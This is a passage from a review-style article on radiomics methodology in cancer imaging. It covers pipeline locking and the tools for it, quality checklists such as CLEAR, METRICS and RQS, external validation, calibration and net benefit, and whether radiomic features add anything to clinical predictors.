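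Santinha and colleagues also recommend relating features to biology. They give the example of entropy, which measures how varied the brightness values are and correlates with tumour heterogeneity. But noise also makes brightness values more varied, so a link found on one scanner may not hold on another. Even a reliable link would only show what the feature measures. For example, a link between texture and vessel density would not show that vessels make the cancer return.

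Claims about treatment are best tested by intervention. Suppose 80% of patients with a high score do well after chemotherapy, compared with 50% of those with a low score. This doesn't show that the score identifies who benefits, because the high-score patients might have done just as well without the drug. If doctors randomly assign patients to receive chemotherapy or not, they can compare the benefit at each level of the score. Researchers can't randomly assign a texture value, but they could change what it supposedly reflects, for example by giving animals a drug that blocks vessel growth, and see whether the feature and the outcome both change.

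A forecast can be useful without a causal explanation. If a man's risk of recurrence really is 70%, his doctors can scan him more often without knowing why the risk is that high. But if they choose a treatment because they expect it to change the outcome, they need causal evidence.

### Whether a clinical model should be simple enough to read

Some researchers would avoid inspection tools by using models that people can read directly, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. Durak and colleagues see a strong argument for preferring a readable model whenever it performs about as well as an opaque one. Demircioğlu's 2022 results suggest that such a model may often exist, because if dozens of models have similar AUCs, some of them may be simple.

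Using an interpretable model can sacrifice little accuracy. In Ye and colleagues' test group, the AUC was 0.758 for logistic regression and 0.779 for the random forest they chose. Guo and colleagues reported a larger gap, with 0.822 for logistic regression and 0.861 for their best model, but they had only 65 test patients and selected that model from several candidates. Still, Fotopoulos and colleagues found that only 5.7% of studies used intrinsically interpretable methods alone.

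However, a short formula isn't always easy to understand. Model C, with coefficients of 100 and −98, is as simple as model B, but a reader would think that x2 strongly lowers the risk. One of the top features in Ye and colleagues' model is the average difference in grey level between neighbouring voxels after a wavelet filter. A doctor could see its coefficient but, unlike with a diameter, could not check its value by looking at the scan. A readable radiomics model therefore needs familiar features as well as a simple formula, and dropping the unfamiliar ones could reduce accuracy, especially where there are enough patients to train a neural network well.

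Others argue that a well-tested opaque model doesn't need explaining. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. If a locked model had predicted accurately at many hospitals and improved patients' outcomes in a randomised trial, a SHAP plot would add little to the case for using it. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation could even lead doctors to trust a wrong prediction.

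One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a drug's composition stays the same across hospitals, while a model's inputs change with the scanner, the software and local habits. A network that relies on chest drains could pass every test at hospitals where doctors insert the drain before the X-ray, then miss untreated patients elsewhere. Inspection might reveal this before anyone is harmed, but testing would reveal it only if the test included untreated patients.

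On balance, testing matters more than explanation for deciding whether to use a model, but inspection is still useful during development. Developers who see a suspicious SHAP value or heat map can change the input and rerun the model to check their suspicion, which a doctor with one patient and one plot usually can't do. Radiomics also can't yet rely much on testing alone, because almost no handcrafted signature has been through the kind of testing that would require.

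## Controls over the whole path from image to prediction

A test result applies only to the exact model that researchers tested. If a hospital receives a list of ten features and their weights, but sorts brightness into different bins or uses another version of the software, it is using a different model. To prevent this, developers can lock the model by fixing every step from image processing to the decision threshold. They also need to give other hospitals a way to check that their copies produce the same results.

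### What has to be fixed

The table shows what the developers of the hypothetical lung cancer model would have to fix and record.

| Part of the path | Example of a record |
|---|---|
| Acquisition limits | Slices of 1 to 3 mm, either of two kernels, with contrast agent |
| Segmentation | Name and version of the outlining software, rules for manual corrections |
| Image processing | 1 mm voxels, linear interpolation, bins 25 HU wide, order of the steps |
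| Software | Version of the feature program and of every library it uses |
| Harmonisation and scaling | Corrections for each known scanner, each feature's training mean and standard deviation |
| Features | The ten selected features and their exact definitions |
| Classifier | The file containing the weights |
| Threshold | High risk at 0.5 or above |

The scaling parameters are easy to overlook. Many models scale each feature value by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. With a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, a value of 20 becomes 1. A hospital that used its own patients' mean of 20 instead would get 0. Tixier, Lopez-Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reproducibility and Deploying Models with the Image2Radiomics Framework*, note that teams rarely share their scaling parameters.

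### How to keep it fixed

Most of the settings can go into a configuration file, a text file that the software reads each time it runs, so nobody has to retype them. The file should state every setting, including those left at their defaults, because the defaults may change in a later version.

A configuration file doesn't keep the software itself from changing, so developers can package the program in a container with the exact versions of all the libraries it needs. The hospital then runs the container without installing the parts separately.

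A hospital can check whether its model file has changed by comparing the file's checksum with the published one. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's entire contents, and altering a single character almost certainly produces a different code. A mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters, since correcting a typing error in a comment would also cause one.

The most direct check is for each hospital to run reference cases after installing the model and after every update. These are anonymised scans supplied with the correct outline, feature values and score. If a score is wrong, the supplied outlines and feature values help to locate the faulty step. The IBSI's reference values, by contrast, test only the image processing and feature calculations.

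Hospitals should compare the predicted probabilities as well as the risk groups. In Tixier and colleagues' experiment, one small change to a formula altered the probabilities by 0.04 on average but moved only 2% of patients to a different group. Ten reference cases would have about an 82% chance of including no such patient, but several of their probabilities would probably differ.

Software can also reject unsuitable scans. Image files record settings such as slice thickness and kernel, so the program can compare them with the acquisition limits before it computes anything. If the man with the lung tumour had a scan with 5 mm slices, the program would return no score and give the reason. The recorded settings don't show whether he moved during the scan, but the program could also flag feature values far outside the range in the training data. If strict limits exclude 30% of patients, the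 model's published accuracy applies only to the other 70%, and doctors need another way to assess the excluded patients.

Locking a model makes it consistent but not accurate. If Becker and colleagues had locked their glioblastoma model before noticing that its bins were far too wide, every hospital would have reproduced the same uninformative texture values. Any correction, including one prompted by monitoring after approval, creates a new version that needs testing.

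### What small changes did to a pancreatic tumour model

Tixier and colleagues measured the effect of a hospital getting one processing step wrong. They tested this on an existing model that detects neuroendocrine tumours of the pancreas on CT. The model computes ten features from the pancreas and passes them to LightGBM, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The team had trained it on 176 patients and tested it on 94.

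The original processing had five main steps:

1. Remove voxels below 0 HU from the outline, to exclude fat around the pancreas.
2. Limit brightness to between −200 and 300 HU, which is called windowing, and rescale it to run from 0 to 255.
3. Resample the scan to 1 mm voxels by linear interpolation.
4. Compute the features with bins 25 units wide.
5. Correct the features for the reconstruction kernel with ComBat, then standardise them.

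The researchers first rebuilt this path in Image2Radiomics, their free software, and obtained exactly the same features and probabilities as before. Several of them had helped develop the original model, so this was easier for them than it would be for an outside hospital. They then made nine changes, one at a time, and ran the original classifier on the altered features. The table shows the AUCs they report for seven of the changes.

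| Change | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| Fat left inside the outline | 0.86 |
| Different formula for rescaling brightness | 0.86 |
| Training and test features standardised separately | 0.86 |
| Brightness not rescaled | 0.85 |
| No resampling | 0.76 |
| Spline interpolation instead of linear | 0.73 |
| No windowing | 0.71 |

In the worst case, the classification changed for 45% of the test patients. Without windowing, the model found only 52% of the tumours. The width of the intensity bins probably explains much of this. After windowing, a bin 25 units wide covers about 49 HU. If the software fits a full CT range of about 4,000 HU into the same 0 to 255 scale, each bin covers about 390 HU, and almost the whole pancreas falls into one or two bins.

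Tixier and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to leave out windowing or resampling by accident. The interpolation result is more worrying because spline is the default in PyRadiomics. A hospital that knew the voxel size but not the interpolation method could easily use spline by mistake, which did more damage than not resampling at all.

Leaving brightness unrescaled makes the bins about half as wide in HU, which should change many texture values considerably, so its small effect is surprising. The effect may be small because the team recalculated the standardisation for each altered version, which would cancel a simple change of scale. A hospital that applied the original mean and standard deviation to altered features would not get this correction, so the experiment may understate the harm.

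The team also retrained the classifier on each altered set of features, as researchers would to reproduce the model from a published description. The AUCs recovered to between 0.79 and 0.86, so most of the altered features still contained useful information, but on a different scale or with different noise. But resampling with a different program that was supposed to do the same thing still changed the classification of 21% of patients. The different rescaling formula changed it for 7%, compared with 2% when the team kept the original classifier.

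Retraining therefore added disagreement of its own, probably because a classifier built from 176 patients is sensitive to tiny differences in its training data. A hospital needs the trained classifier as well as the method for building it. Tixier and colleagues studied only one model, and they suggest that another type of classifier might be less sensitive. Still, some patients' predictions can change even when the AUC falls by only 0.01.

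### Software that records the path

Image2Radiomics keeps the processing steps, their order and their settings in one text file, and the harmonisation and scaling numbers in another. A script then prepares a version for new patients that uses the stored numbers instead of calculating new ones. Developers can share both files along with the classifier, and the receiving hospital doesn't have to write any code. But the software depends on several other packages, so a hospital would still need to match their versions.

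Salmanpour, Pouria and colleagues (2025), in *PySERA*, describe a free program that computes 487 standardised features, along with others. It contributes to control mainly by saving the settings and a log of the run in the same spreadsheet as the feature values. The team reports bit-for-bit identical output on Windows, Linux and macOS. Automated tests check the feature calculations, and more than 94% of values matched the IBSI references in every configuration tested.

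PySERA also shows why "default settings" is an inadequate description. By default it leaves voxels at their original size, and if the user turns resampling on, it uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, whereas PyRadiomics uses spline. Another option artificially enlarges regions of fewer than ten voxels so that the program can return a value. This might be convenient in research, but rejecting the case would be safer in a clinic.

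The paper itself shows how easily a written description can go wrong. Its methods section lists four classifiers, including logistic regression and a support vector machine, but the results come from four others, including nearest neighbours and a Gaussian process. A file exported from the analysis would have shown which ones the team used.

MEDiml can export such a file. *Medical Image Analysis with Machine Learning (MEDiml)* (Ait Lhaj Loutfi, Provost and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop application in which researchers connect processing steps on screen, and a programming package that does the calculations. Because both use the same code, the application can convert a workflow built on screen into a program that another team can read and run. None of the eight other tools in the developers' comparison generates code from a graphical workflow.

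MEDiml also encourages simpler models. It trains a model on shape features, then adds intensity, texture and filtered-image features in turn, and keeps the simplest version that no more complex version significantly outperforms. In five cancer tasks with 2,104 scans in total, shape features were enough for two tasks, adding intensity was enough for two more, and the fifth also needed texture, so no task needed filtered-image features.

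A simpler model has fewer settings to lock, because shape features need no bins or filters. But a test on few patients can miss a real benefit from texture, so in small datasets the method tends to favour the simpler model whether or not that is justified. The AUCs were also modest, at 0.65 to 0.82.

### Checklists and scores

Software records only the steps performed in it. Several tools cover the rest of a study, some assessing whether a paper describes what the team did and others whether the team did it well.

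*CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)* (Kocak, Baessler and colleagues, 2023) belongs to the first group. It has 58 items, of which 56 are essential. The items cover much of what a locked model needs, including software versions, resampling and discretisation settings, the ComBat options, and sharing of the settings and final model files. A ready-to-use version of the model is recommended but not essential.

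Two items leave room for error. One allows a paper to state that all remaining settings were defaults, which is useful only if the reader knows the program and version. The other, on feature scaling, describes applying the procedure "independently" to the test set, which some readers could take as advice to calculate a new mean and standard deviation from the test data.

*METhodological RadiomICs Score (METRICS)* (Kocak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2024) presents a score that 59 experts from 19 countries developed to rate a study's methods. The score has 30 items, with different weights that add up to 100%. Suppose a team computes 1,000 features for 40 patients and writes that it included every available patient. This meets CLEAR's item on sample size, because the team has explained where the number came from. But the team would probably lose 3 percentage points on the METRICS item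 on whether the number of features suits the amount of data.

A handcrafted model from a single hospital, with no external test and nothing shared, could score about 85% on METRICS, which falls in the category its developers call "excellent". External testing is worth only 7.5% of the score, and sharing data, code and the model is worth 0.75% each.

The low weight for sharing comes partly from the formula. The experts ranked nine categories, and the formula gave the lowest-ranked category 1 point, the next 2, and so on up to 9. The points add up to 45, so whichever category came last would get about 1/45, or 2.2%, however important the experts thought it was. Kocak and colleagues say the result means that a sound study design comes first, not that sharing is unimportant.

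The older Radiomics Quality Score (RQS), from 2017, has 16 criteria and runs from −8 to 36 points. *The accuracy and quality of image-based artificial intelligence for muscle-invasive bladder cancer* lists them all. A prospective study registered in advance earns 7 points, sharing data and code earns up to 4, and validation scores between −5 and 5. Percentages are usually calculated out of 36, so 11 points is 31%. A study that lacks all four of registered prospective design, phantom scans, repeat imaging and cost-effectiveness analysis misses 10 points, so it can score at most 72%.

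The European Society of Radiology's *EuSoMII Radiomics Auditing Group Initiative* notes that the creators of the RQS meant it as a quality seal for each new model. Researchers have mostly used it instead to grade published papers.

*Radiomics Quality Score 2.0* (2025) adds fairness, explainability, quality control and harmonisation to the score. It also introduces nine radiomics readiness levels, modelled on the scale engineers use to describe how close a technology is to practical use. The levels help distinguish a carefully conducted early experiment from a model ready for a clinical trial, which could otherwise get the same percentage score.

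TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a reporting guideline for prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Kocak and colleagues point out in the CLEAR paper that the original TRIPOD did not cover details such as feature extraction, so a radiomics team would benefit from using CLEAR too. Pozzi and colleagues recommend choosing among these guidelines according to the scope of the study.

### How published papers measure up

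*Quality of radiomics research* (Keles, Kocak and colleagues, 2025), the largest audit of distinct papers, collected RQS results for 1,574 papers from 89 reviews. The median score was 31%, and a quarter of the papers scored 14% or less. The yearly median rose almost continuously from 2014 to 2023, with a rank correlation of 0.908 between score and year.

That correlation measures how steady the rise was, not how large it was. *Evaluating the impact of the Radiomics Quality Score*, which covers 3,258 scores, gives a better idea of the size, with a mean of 5.6 points for papers from before 2018 and 10.1 for later ones (16% and 28% of the maximum). Across individual papers, the correlation between score and publication year was only 0.32, so a recent paper can easily score lower than an old one. Only 7.2% of the scores reached half the maximum.

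Scores from different tools are not comparable. Four reviews each scored the same papers with two tools: *Radiomics for differentiating radiation-induced brain injury from recurrence in gliomas*, *Methodological quality of cardiac CT and MRI radiomics studies*, *Radiomics for Predicting the Efficacy of Immunotherapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* and *Post-radiotherapy stage III/IV non-small cell lung cancer radiomics research*. The table shows median scores, except for brain tumours, where it shows means.

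| Subject of the papers | METRICS | CLEAR | RQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 57% | – | 16% |
| Heart | 60% | – | 36% |
| Liver cancer | 72.5% | – | 41.7% |
| Lung cancer | – | 56% | 18% |

The liver cancer papers had a "good" median METRICS score although they met only 6.1% of the items on sharing.

Raters also disagree about the same paper. Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of methodological radiomics score (METRICS)*, had two groups of three raters score 34 papers. The ICC was 0.39 in the untrained group and 0.43 in the group given an hour of training. Two experienced raters from different groups reached 0.87, so experience may help more than brief training, though this comes from only one pair. Kocak, Ammirabile and colleagues (2025) have since published worked examples in *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for METRICS (METRICS-E3)*.

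CLEAR scores also vary between raters. In *MRI radiomics of pancreatic tumours*, five raters gave one paper scores from 46% to 82% before they agreed on common rules. The analysis of 3,258 RQS scores also found outright errors in 39 of the 98 reviews that could be checked. Averages over many papers are more reliable than any single score, provided the raters aren't all biased in the same direction.

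Few teams use the checklists. *CLEAR guideline for radiomics* (Cuocolo, 2024) put adoption of the CLEAR checklist at 2%, but the count ended in June 2024, only 13 months after CLEAR was published, so many of the papers must have been under way before it existed. Of 45 papers that adopted CLEAR, 26 included a completed checklist, and teams rated their own adherence an average of 21 percentage points higher than experts did. The experts found 15 items, mostly on sharing, that fewer than half the papers met, whereas the teams' own ratings showed only 3.

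*Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics*, cited by Pozzi and colleagues, found the same pattern with other tools. Only 7 of 117 papers included any completed checklist or score, and where authors had scored their own work, they gave higher scores than the reviewers did.

Sharing data and code is just as rare. *Towards reproducible radiomics research* examined 257 papers from leading radiology journals in 2021 and 2022. It found that 6% shared data or used public data, 7% shared code, and 3% did both. Half gave the model's formula or the coefficients of its features, but these aren't enough to obtain the same prediction. If a hospital's bins make contrast six times as large, the published coefficient for contrast will give a different result.

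### Why adoption is low

Privacy is an obstacle to sharing scans. Pozzi and colleagues cite a sample of 149 papers in which 91% used private data, and Tixier and colleagues, who argue for reproducibility, could not release their own patients' data for privacy or ethical reasons. But a configuration file or a list of ten coefficients contains no patient data, so privacy can't explain why code is almost as rare as data. CLEAR suggests that teams that can't share their scans demonstrate their code on a similar public dataset.

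Effort and incentives seem to explain the missing code better. Preparing a container, documentation and reference cases takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Sharing them also makes errors easier to find. Pozzi and colleagues argue that careers depend much more on new and positive results than on replication or correction, so methods that produce publishable papers spread even when they are less reliable. They think this can happen without any misconduct.

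The problem is wider than radiomics. *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* found that 19% of 306 cancer papers from 2019 declared their data public, but under 1% met the main standards for making data easy to find and reuse. Barry, Kendrick and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The long and winding road of radiomics* that radiomics still has problems with standardisation, reproducibility, validation and access to data after more than a decade.

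Journals could change the incentives by requiring the files before they accept a paper. A reviewer who runs one reference case and gets the published score has checked most of the path, whereas a tick beside "code shared" proves little, as the inflated self-ratings show. Journals can also review a study's plan and agree to publish before anyone knows the results, which would give the team less reason to keep adjusting its pipeline after seeing them. Pozzi and colleagues cite research, mostly from psychology, in which 44% of papers accepted this way reported positive findings, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

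### Whether a high score predicts a model that works elsewhere

No published study seems to have scored papers first and then measured how well their models perform at new hospitals, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Keles and colleagues found that papers with better validation had higher scores, even after allowing for the points that validation itself earns. This suggests that teams that validate well are careful in other ways too, but not that their models perform well at new hospitals. Pozzi and colleagues cite a review of endometrial cancer in which papers with a higher RQS had a lower risk of bias and reported better performance. Good methods might produce better models, but the performance figures came from the papers themselves.

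The link is probably weak, because a paper earns the METRICS points for external testing by doing the test, even if the model fails it. Most other items assess the study rather than the model, so a flawless study of a feature unrelated to the disease would score well. Disagreement between raters weakens the link further. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.43, their correlation with any outcome can't be expected to exceed about 0.65, the square root of 0.43, even if true quality completely determined the outcome.

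The METRICS developers, Kocak and colleagues, warn in their paper that a high RQS does not guarantee a good study. According to an overview of CLEAR and METRICS on the European Society of Radiology (ESR) website, it is uncertain whether the tools improve studies or help models reach the clinic.

A low score is probably more informative than a high one, which at best means the model is worth testing. If a paper omits the bin width or the software version, another hospital can't run the model as the developers built it, however accurate it was.

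## Testing a model at other hospitals and against existing clinical predictors

When a team sets aside 60 of its 200 patients for testing, those 60 had the same scanners, radiologists and referral routes as the other 140. A model can do well on them by relying on a pattern that holds only at that hospital. For example, if the hospital sends its sickest patients to its newest scanner, sharper images will go with worse outcomes in both the training and test patients, and even flawless nested cross-validation would not show that the pattern is specific to the hospital.

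External validation means testing a locked model on patients from hospitals that had no part in building it. The scanner, the person drawing the outline and the mix of patients all change at once. This makes the test realistic, but if accuracy drops, researchers can't tell from the result alone which change caused it. A good result is also evidence only about hospitals like those in the test. Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues titled *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

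### How often teams test elsewhere

Most radiomics teams don't test their models at other hospitals. Pozzi and colleagues found that 121 (81%) of a sample of 149 papers from leading radiology journals had no external validation, and in a separate sample of 117 papers the figure was 79%. Kocak and colleagues' audit of 1,574 papers, *Quality of radiomics research*, found that 14% reported external validation and 32% had no separate validation data. *Radiomics from Routine CT and PET/CT Imaging in Laryngeal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2026) found 14 studies that forecast survival or recurrence, most of which had only internal tests.

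Existing external tests are often small. *Radiomics Beyond the Hype* (Horvat, Papanikolaou and Koh, 2024) suggests validating a model on about a third as many patients as it was trained on, such as 33 patients for a model trained on 100. If half of those 33 had the event, an AUC of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.92, which covers both a nearly useless model and an excellent one. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side of the AUC would take about 360 patients.

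### What happens to performance

One of the clearest examples is a PET signature for patients having a second course of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. It predicts whether the next recurrence will lie inside or outside the re-treated area. Its developers, who had at most 40 patients with a further recurrence, reported a balanced accuracy of 84.5% (the average of the percentages classified correctly in the two groups, so guessing gives 50%). Pozzi and colleagues report that when Beddok and colleagues tested the signature on independent patients in 2025, its balanced accuracy was 70%. Resetting the cut-off raised this to 78%.

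The partial recovery suggests that some of the loss came from a shift in the scores, which a new cut-off can correct. But if the researchers chose the new cut-off using the same patients they tested it on, 78% is a best case. The signature would need testing on another group of patients, with the new cut-off fixed in advance.

When a model performs worse at another hospital than it did in training, part of the drop comes from overfitting, which would also appear in new patients at the original hospital, and the rest comes from changing hospitals. An internal test on new patients at the original hospital separates the two. The table gives results from two reviews, *Radiomics for Predicting the Efficacy of Immunotherapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* and *Research Progress of MRI-based Radiomics in Rectal Cancer* (Zhu, Shao and Gu, 2026). The liver cancer figures are c-indices and the others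 are AUCs.

| Model | Training | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer, survival (Xu) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Liver cancer, survival (Vithayathil) | 0.77 | – | 0.63 |
| Rectal cancer, DNA repair defect (Cai) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Rectal cancer, KRAS mutation (Cui) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Rectal cancer, spread into small vessels (Ning, with clinical data) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

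Almost all of the 0.07 drop in Xu's model occurred within the original patient group, so its problem was mainly overfitting. Cai's model dropped in internal testing, then by about as much again on external patients. Vithayathil's model had no internal test, so nobody can tell how much of its drop came from the new hospital. The same team's model for predicting how long the cancer would stay under control fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. Cui's and Ning's models lost little accuracy on external patients, although Cui's was never very accurate.

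Yu and colleagues, in a review cited by Pozzi and colleagues, found that 70 of 86 deep learning algorithms for radiological diagnosis did worse on external data, with a median change in AUC of −0.046. If changing hospitals made no difference, only about half would have done worse by chance, so the loss is real, but it is usually moderate. *Quantitative Imaging Advances in HPV-Positive Oropharyngeal Carcinoma* reports that one network that predicts a throat tumour's HPV status from CT had an AUC of 0.735 on 92 patients from five Italian centres.

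Sometimes the external result is better. In *Habitat analysis based on magnetic resonance imaging* (2025), the result for a model that tells prostate cancer from benign enlargement rose from 0.899 to 0.963 at the second centre, although one of the model's two imaging scores fell slightly, from 0.883 to 0.865. The model was the same at both centres, so the rise must come from chance or from patients who were easier to tell apart. Chance or a harder mix of patients can also make a sound model look worse than it is.

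An external test is hard to interpret if the model wasn't locked. In *Pre-Treatment PET Radiomics for Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Cervical Cancer* (2025), performance fell on external data, but the outlines on those scans left out the lymph nodes, and a different pipeline extracted the features. The test therefore evaluated a somewhat different model from the one the researchers had built.

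### A prostate cancer model at a second hospital

Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiparametric MRI-based habitat and peritumoral radiomics integrating semi-automated segmentation for preoperative prediction*, give enough detail to examine a drop in performance more closely. Their model uses MRI to predict whether a prostate cancer is high-grade, which matters because doctors often monitor lower-grade cancers instead of treating them. The team divided each tumour into three subregions by brightness pattern and computed features from each subregion and from shells of tissue around the tumour. They trained the model on 145 men from one hospital in Tianjin and tested it on 63 others from the same hospital and 66 from a second. The table shows the AUCs.

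| Model | Same hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.860 | 0.727 |
| Whole tumour | 0.866 | 0.777 |
| Subregions | 0.897 | 0.782 |
| 5 mm shell around the tumour | 0.869 | 0.785 |
| Clinical, subregions and shell combined | 0.903 | 0.797 |

Hua and colleagues, who didn't harmonise the features, suggest that differences in scanners, settings and patients all contributed to the fall. The patients may have mattered more than the scanners. The clinical model's performance fell by more than the combined model's, and its only stated predictor is the tumour's largest diameter, which depends much less on the scanner than texture does. Tumours at the second hospital were smaller (28 mm on average, compared with 43 mm) and more alike in size, which makes it harder to rank patients by size or by anything related to it. The fall could also be due to chance. With so few test patients,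 a gap as large as 0.106 would arise about 15% of the time even if the model were equally good at both hospitals.

At the second hospital, the combined model outperformed the clinical one by 0.07, which would be useful if it held up. But the clinical model is a weak baseline. It leaves out PSA density (the blood level of a prostate protein divided by prostate size), which had a much stronger link with high-grade cancer in the team's single-variable analysis when compared on the same scale. It also leaves out the score that radiologists routinely assign to prostate MRI.

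The clinical model's training AUC of 0.806 is also hard to reconcile with the reported odds ratio for diameter alone, 1.010 per millimetre, which implies an AUC of roughly 0.56. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the model contained more than the paper states.

The combined model's warnings were also less reliable at the second hospital. There, 78% of the men it flagged had high-grade cancer, compared with 94% at the first hospital, although high-grade cancer was about equally common in the two groups (58% and 62%).

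### Good ranking with wrong risks

The AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the event.

Suppose the lung cancer model is used at a hospital that catches tumours earlier, so recurrence is half as common as the model predicts. For simplicity, assume the model gives each of 1,000 patients one of three scores.

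| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Recurrences | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 4% | 10 | 2% |
| Middle | 300 | 24% | 36 | 12% |
| High | 200 | 80% | 80 | 40% |

The AUC is 0.82, which most researchers would call good. But the model predicts 252 recurrences and only 126 occur. If doctors offer chemotherapy to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they will offer it to all 300 patients in the middle group, whose actual risk is 12%. Halving every predicted risk would fix the problem without changing the AUC.

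Overfitting causes a different error by making predictions too extreme. The model might predict 5% for patients whose risk is 15%, and 90% for patients whose risk is 70%. Statisticians detect this with the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. Halving the predicted risks wouldn't fix this, because the low ones need to go up.

Either correction requires outcomes from the new hospital. For a model that predicts recurrence within two years, that means following local patients for two years or finding enough past patients who had a suitable scan.

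Few papers give readers a way to spot these errors. Pozzi and colleagues cite two reviews. In one, of models that predict papillomavirus status in throat cancer, 1 of 19 studies reported calibration. In the other, of models that predict MGMT methylation, a chemical change in a gene in brain tumours, 2 of 26 did. Nearly all of these studies reported how well the model distinguished patients with the virus or methylation from those without.

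When papers report calibration, the evidence is often weak. *Cervical lymph node response to 131I therapy in differentiated thyroid cancer* (2026) infers good calibration from a Hosmer–Lemeshow test with P > 0.27. This test checks whether predicted and observed numbers differ by more than chance would produce, and in a small study chance can produce large differences. If 20 patients have a predicted risk of 60% and 9 of them have the event instead of 12, this is compatible with perfect calibration, but also with a true risk of 45%. Hua and colleagues published calibration curves for both hospitals and describe the agreement as strong, but 66 patients are too few to establish that.

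### Weighing the benefit against the harm

Even accurate risks are useful only if they lead to better decisions. Net benefit measures this by counting the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracting a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of true positives, FP is the number of false positives, and pt is the risk at which a doctor would treat. The penalty for a false positive depends on pt. A doctor who is just willing to treat at a risk of 20% accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive (0.2/0.8 = 0.25). For a harsher treatment, the doctor might set pt at 50%, and one false positive would then cancel one true positive.

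Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients will have a recurrence and pt is 20%. A radiomics model selects 150 of those 200, along with 150 patients who would have stayed well. Its net benefit is 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.25, or 0.1125. A clinical model based on age and stage finds the same number of recurrences but has 160 false positives, so its net benefit is 0.15 − 0.16 × 0.25, or 0.11.

The difference of 0.0025 comes from ten fewer unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients. The hospital would have to outline and process 100 tumours to spare one person an unnecessary treatment. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the treatment is and how much work the software saves. A test on a few hundred patients couldn't reliably distinguish a difference this small from chance.

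Treating everyone would give a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, and treating nobody also gives 0. The radiomics model looks very good compared with these two alternatives, even though nearly all of its benefit comes from age and stage. This is the comparison made in the thyroid study, where the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from about 10% to 50%. Hua and colleagues made a more informative comparison by also plotting net benefit for their clinical model, though that was the weak model based on diameter.

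Bad calibration lowers net benefit. In the hospital where recurrence was half as common as predicted, treating everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20% gives 116 true positives and 384 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.020. Halving the predicted risks leaves only the high-risk group at or above 20%, with 80 true positives and 120 false positives, and raises the net benefit to 0.050.

### Comparisons with existing predictors

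To find out what radiomics adds, a team has to build a good clinical model from the same training patients, add the radiomic features, and compare the two versions on new patients. Pozzi and colleagues report that 44% of the 149 sampled papers did not compare radiomics with any non-radiomic method. In a review of models for treatment response in lung cancer, only two studies compared their model with the current gold standard.

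Several of the direct comparisons that Pozzi and colleagues describe found little or no gain:

- **Prostate radiotherapy.** Zhong, Davey and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients would see their cancer return. Adding MRI radiomics to a clinical model raised the c-index from 0.69 to 0.70, which means ranking one more pair of patients correctly in every hundred.
- **Advanced melanoma.** Ter Maat, van Duin and colleagues (2023) predicted who would benefit from checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. CT radiomics was no improvement on a simpler clinical model.
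- **Rectal cancer.** Peng, Wan and colleagues (2023) predicted whether chemotherapy and radiotherapy would eliminate the tumour before surgery. MRI radiomics had no definite added value over clinical models.

The features may still have been informative despite these results. A feature can predict an outcome well and still add nothing if it repeats what doctors already know, as texture features that mostly measure tumour volume would. It's also harder to improve on a good clinical model than a poor one, so results will differ between diseases.

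Many papers report how much clinical data adds to a radiomics model, when they should report how much radiomics adds to clinical data. Adding clinical data raised the external c-index of Xu's liver cancer model from 0.69 to 0.74, and that of Vithayathil's from 0.63 to 0.67. Adding clinical data and a radiologist's findings raised the external AUC of Cai's rectal cancer model from 0.59 to 0.85. If the clinical data and the radiologist's findings would have reached 0.85 on their own, the radiomic features contributed nothing.

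Some results are more encouraging. Zhu and colleagues describe a model by Zheng and colleagues that combines several types of MRI to predict whether rectal cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. It had an AUC of 0.880 in an external test and did significantly better than two competing models. Zhu and colleagues also report an external AUC of 0.974 for a model that predicts the DNA repair defect, but that deep-learning model used clinical data and microscope images of the tumour as well as MRI. Pathologists already test tumour tissue for this defect, so the microscope images may account for most of the model's accuracy.

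*Development and External Validation of a PET Radiomic Model for Prognostication* (2023) comes closer to the right design. The researchers studied two groups of patients with head and neck cancer who took the drug afatinib before surgery, training on each group in turn and testing on the other. The radiomic model predicted survival better than the clinical model, and combining the two worked best. But the groups had only 20 and 34 patients, too few to estimate either model well, so the radiomic model may have done better only because the clinical model was weak.

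On this evidence, radiomics sometimes adds to clinical predictors, but the gains are largest in small tests or against poor clinical models. Zheng's result is the most promising, but it would be more persuasive if another group repeated it and compared radiomics with everything a radiologist normally reports about the lymph nodes.

### The strength of the pooled evidence

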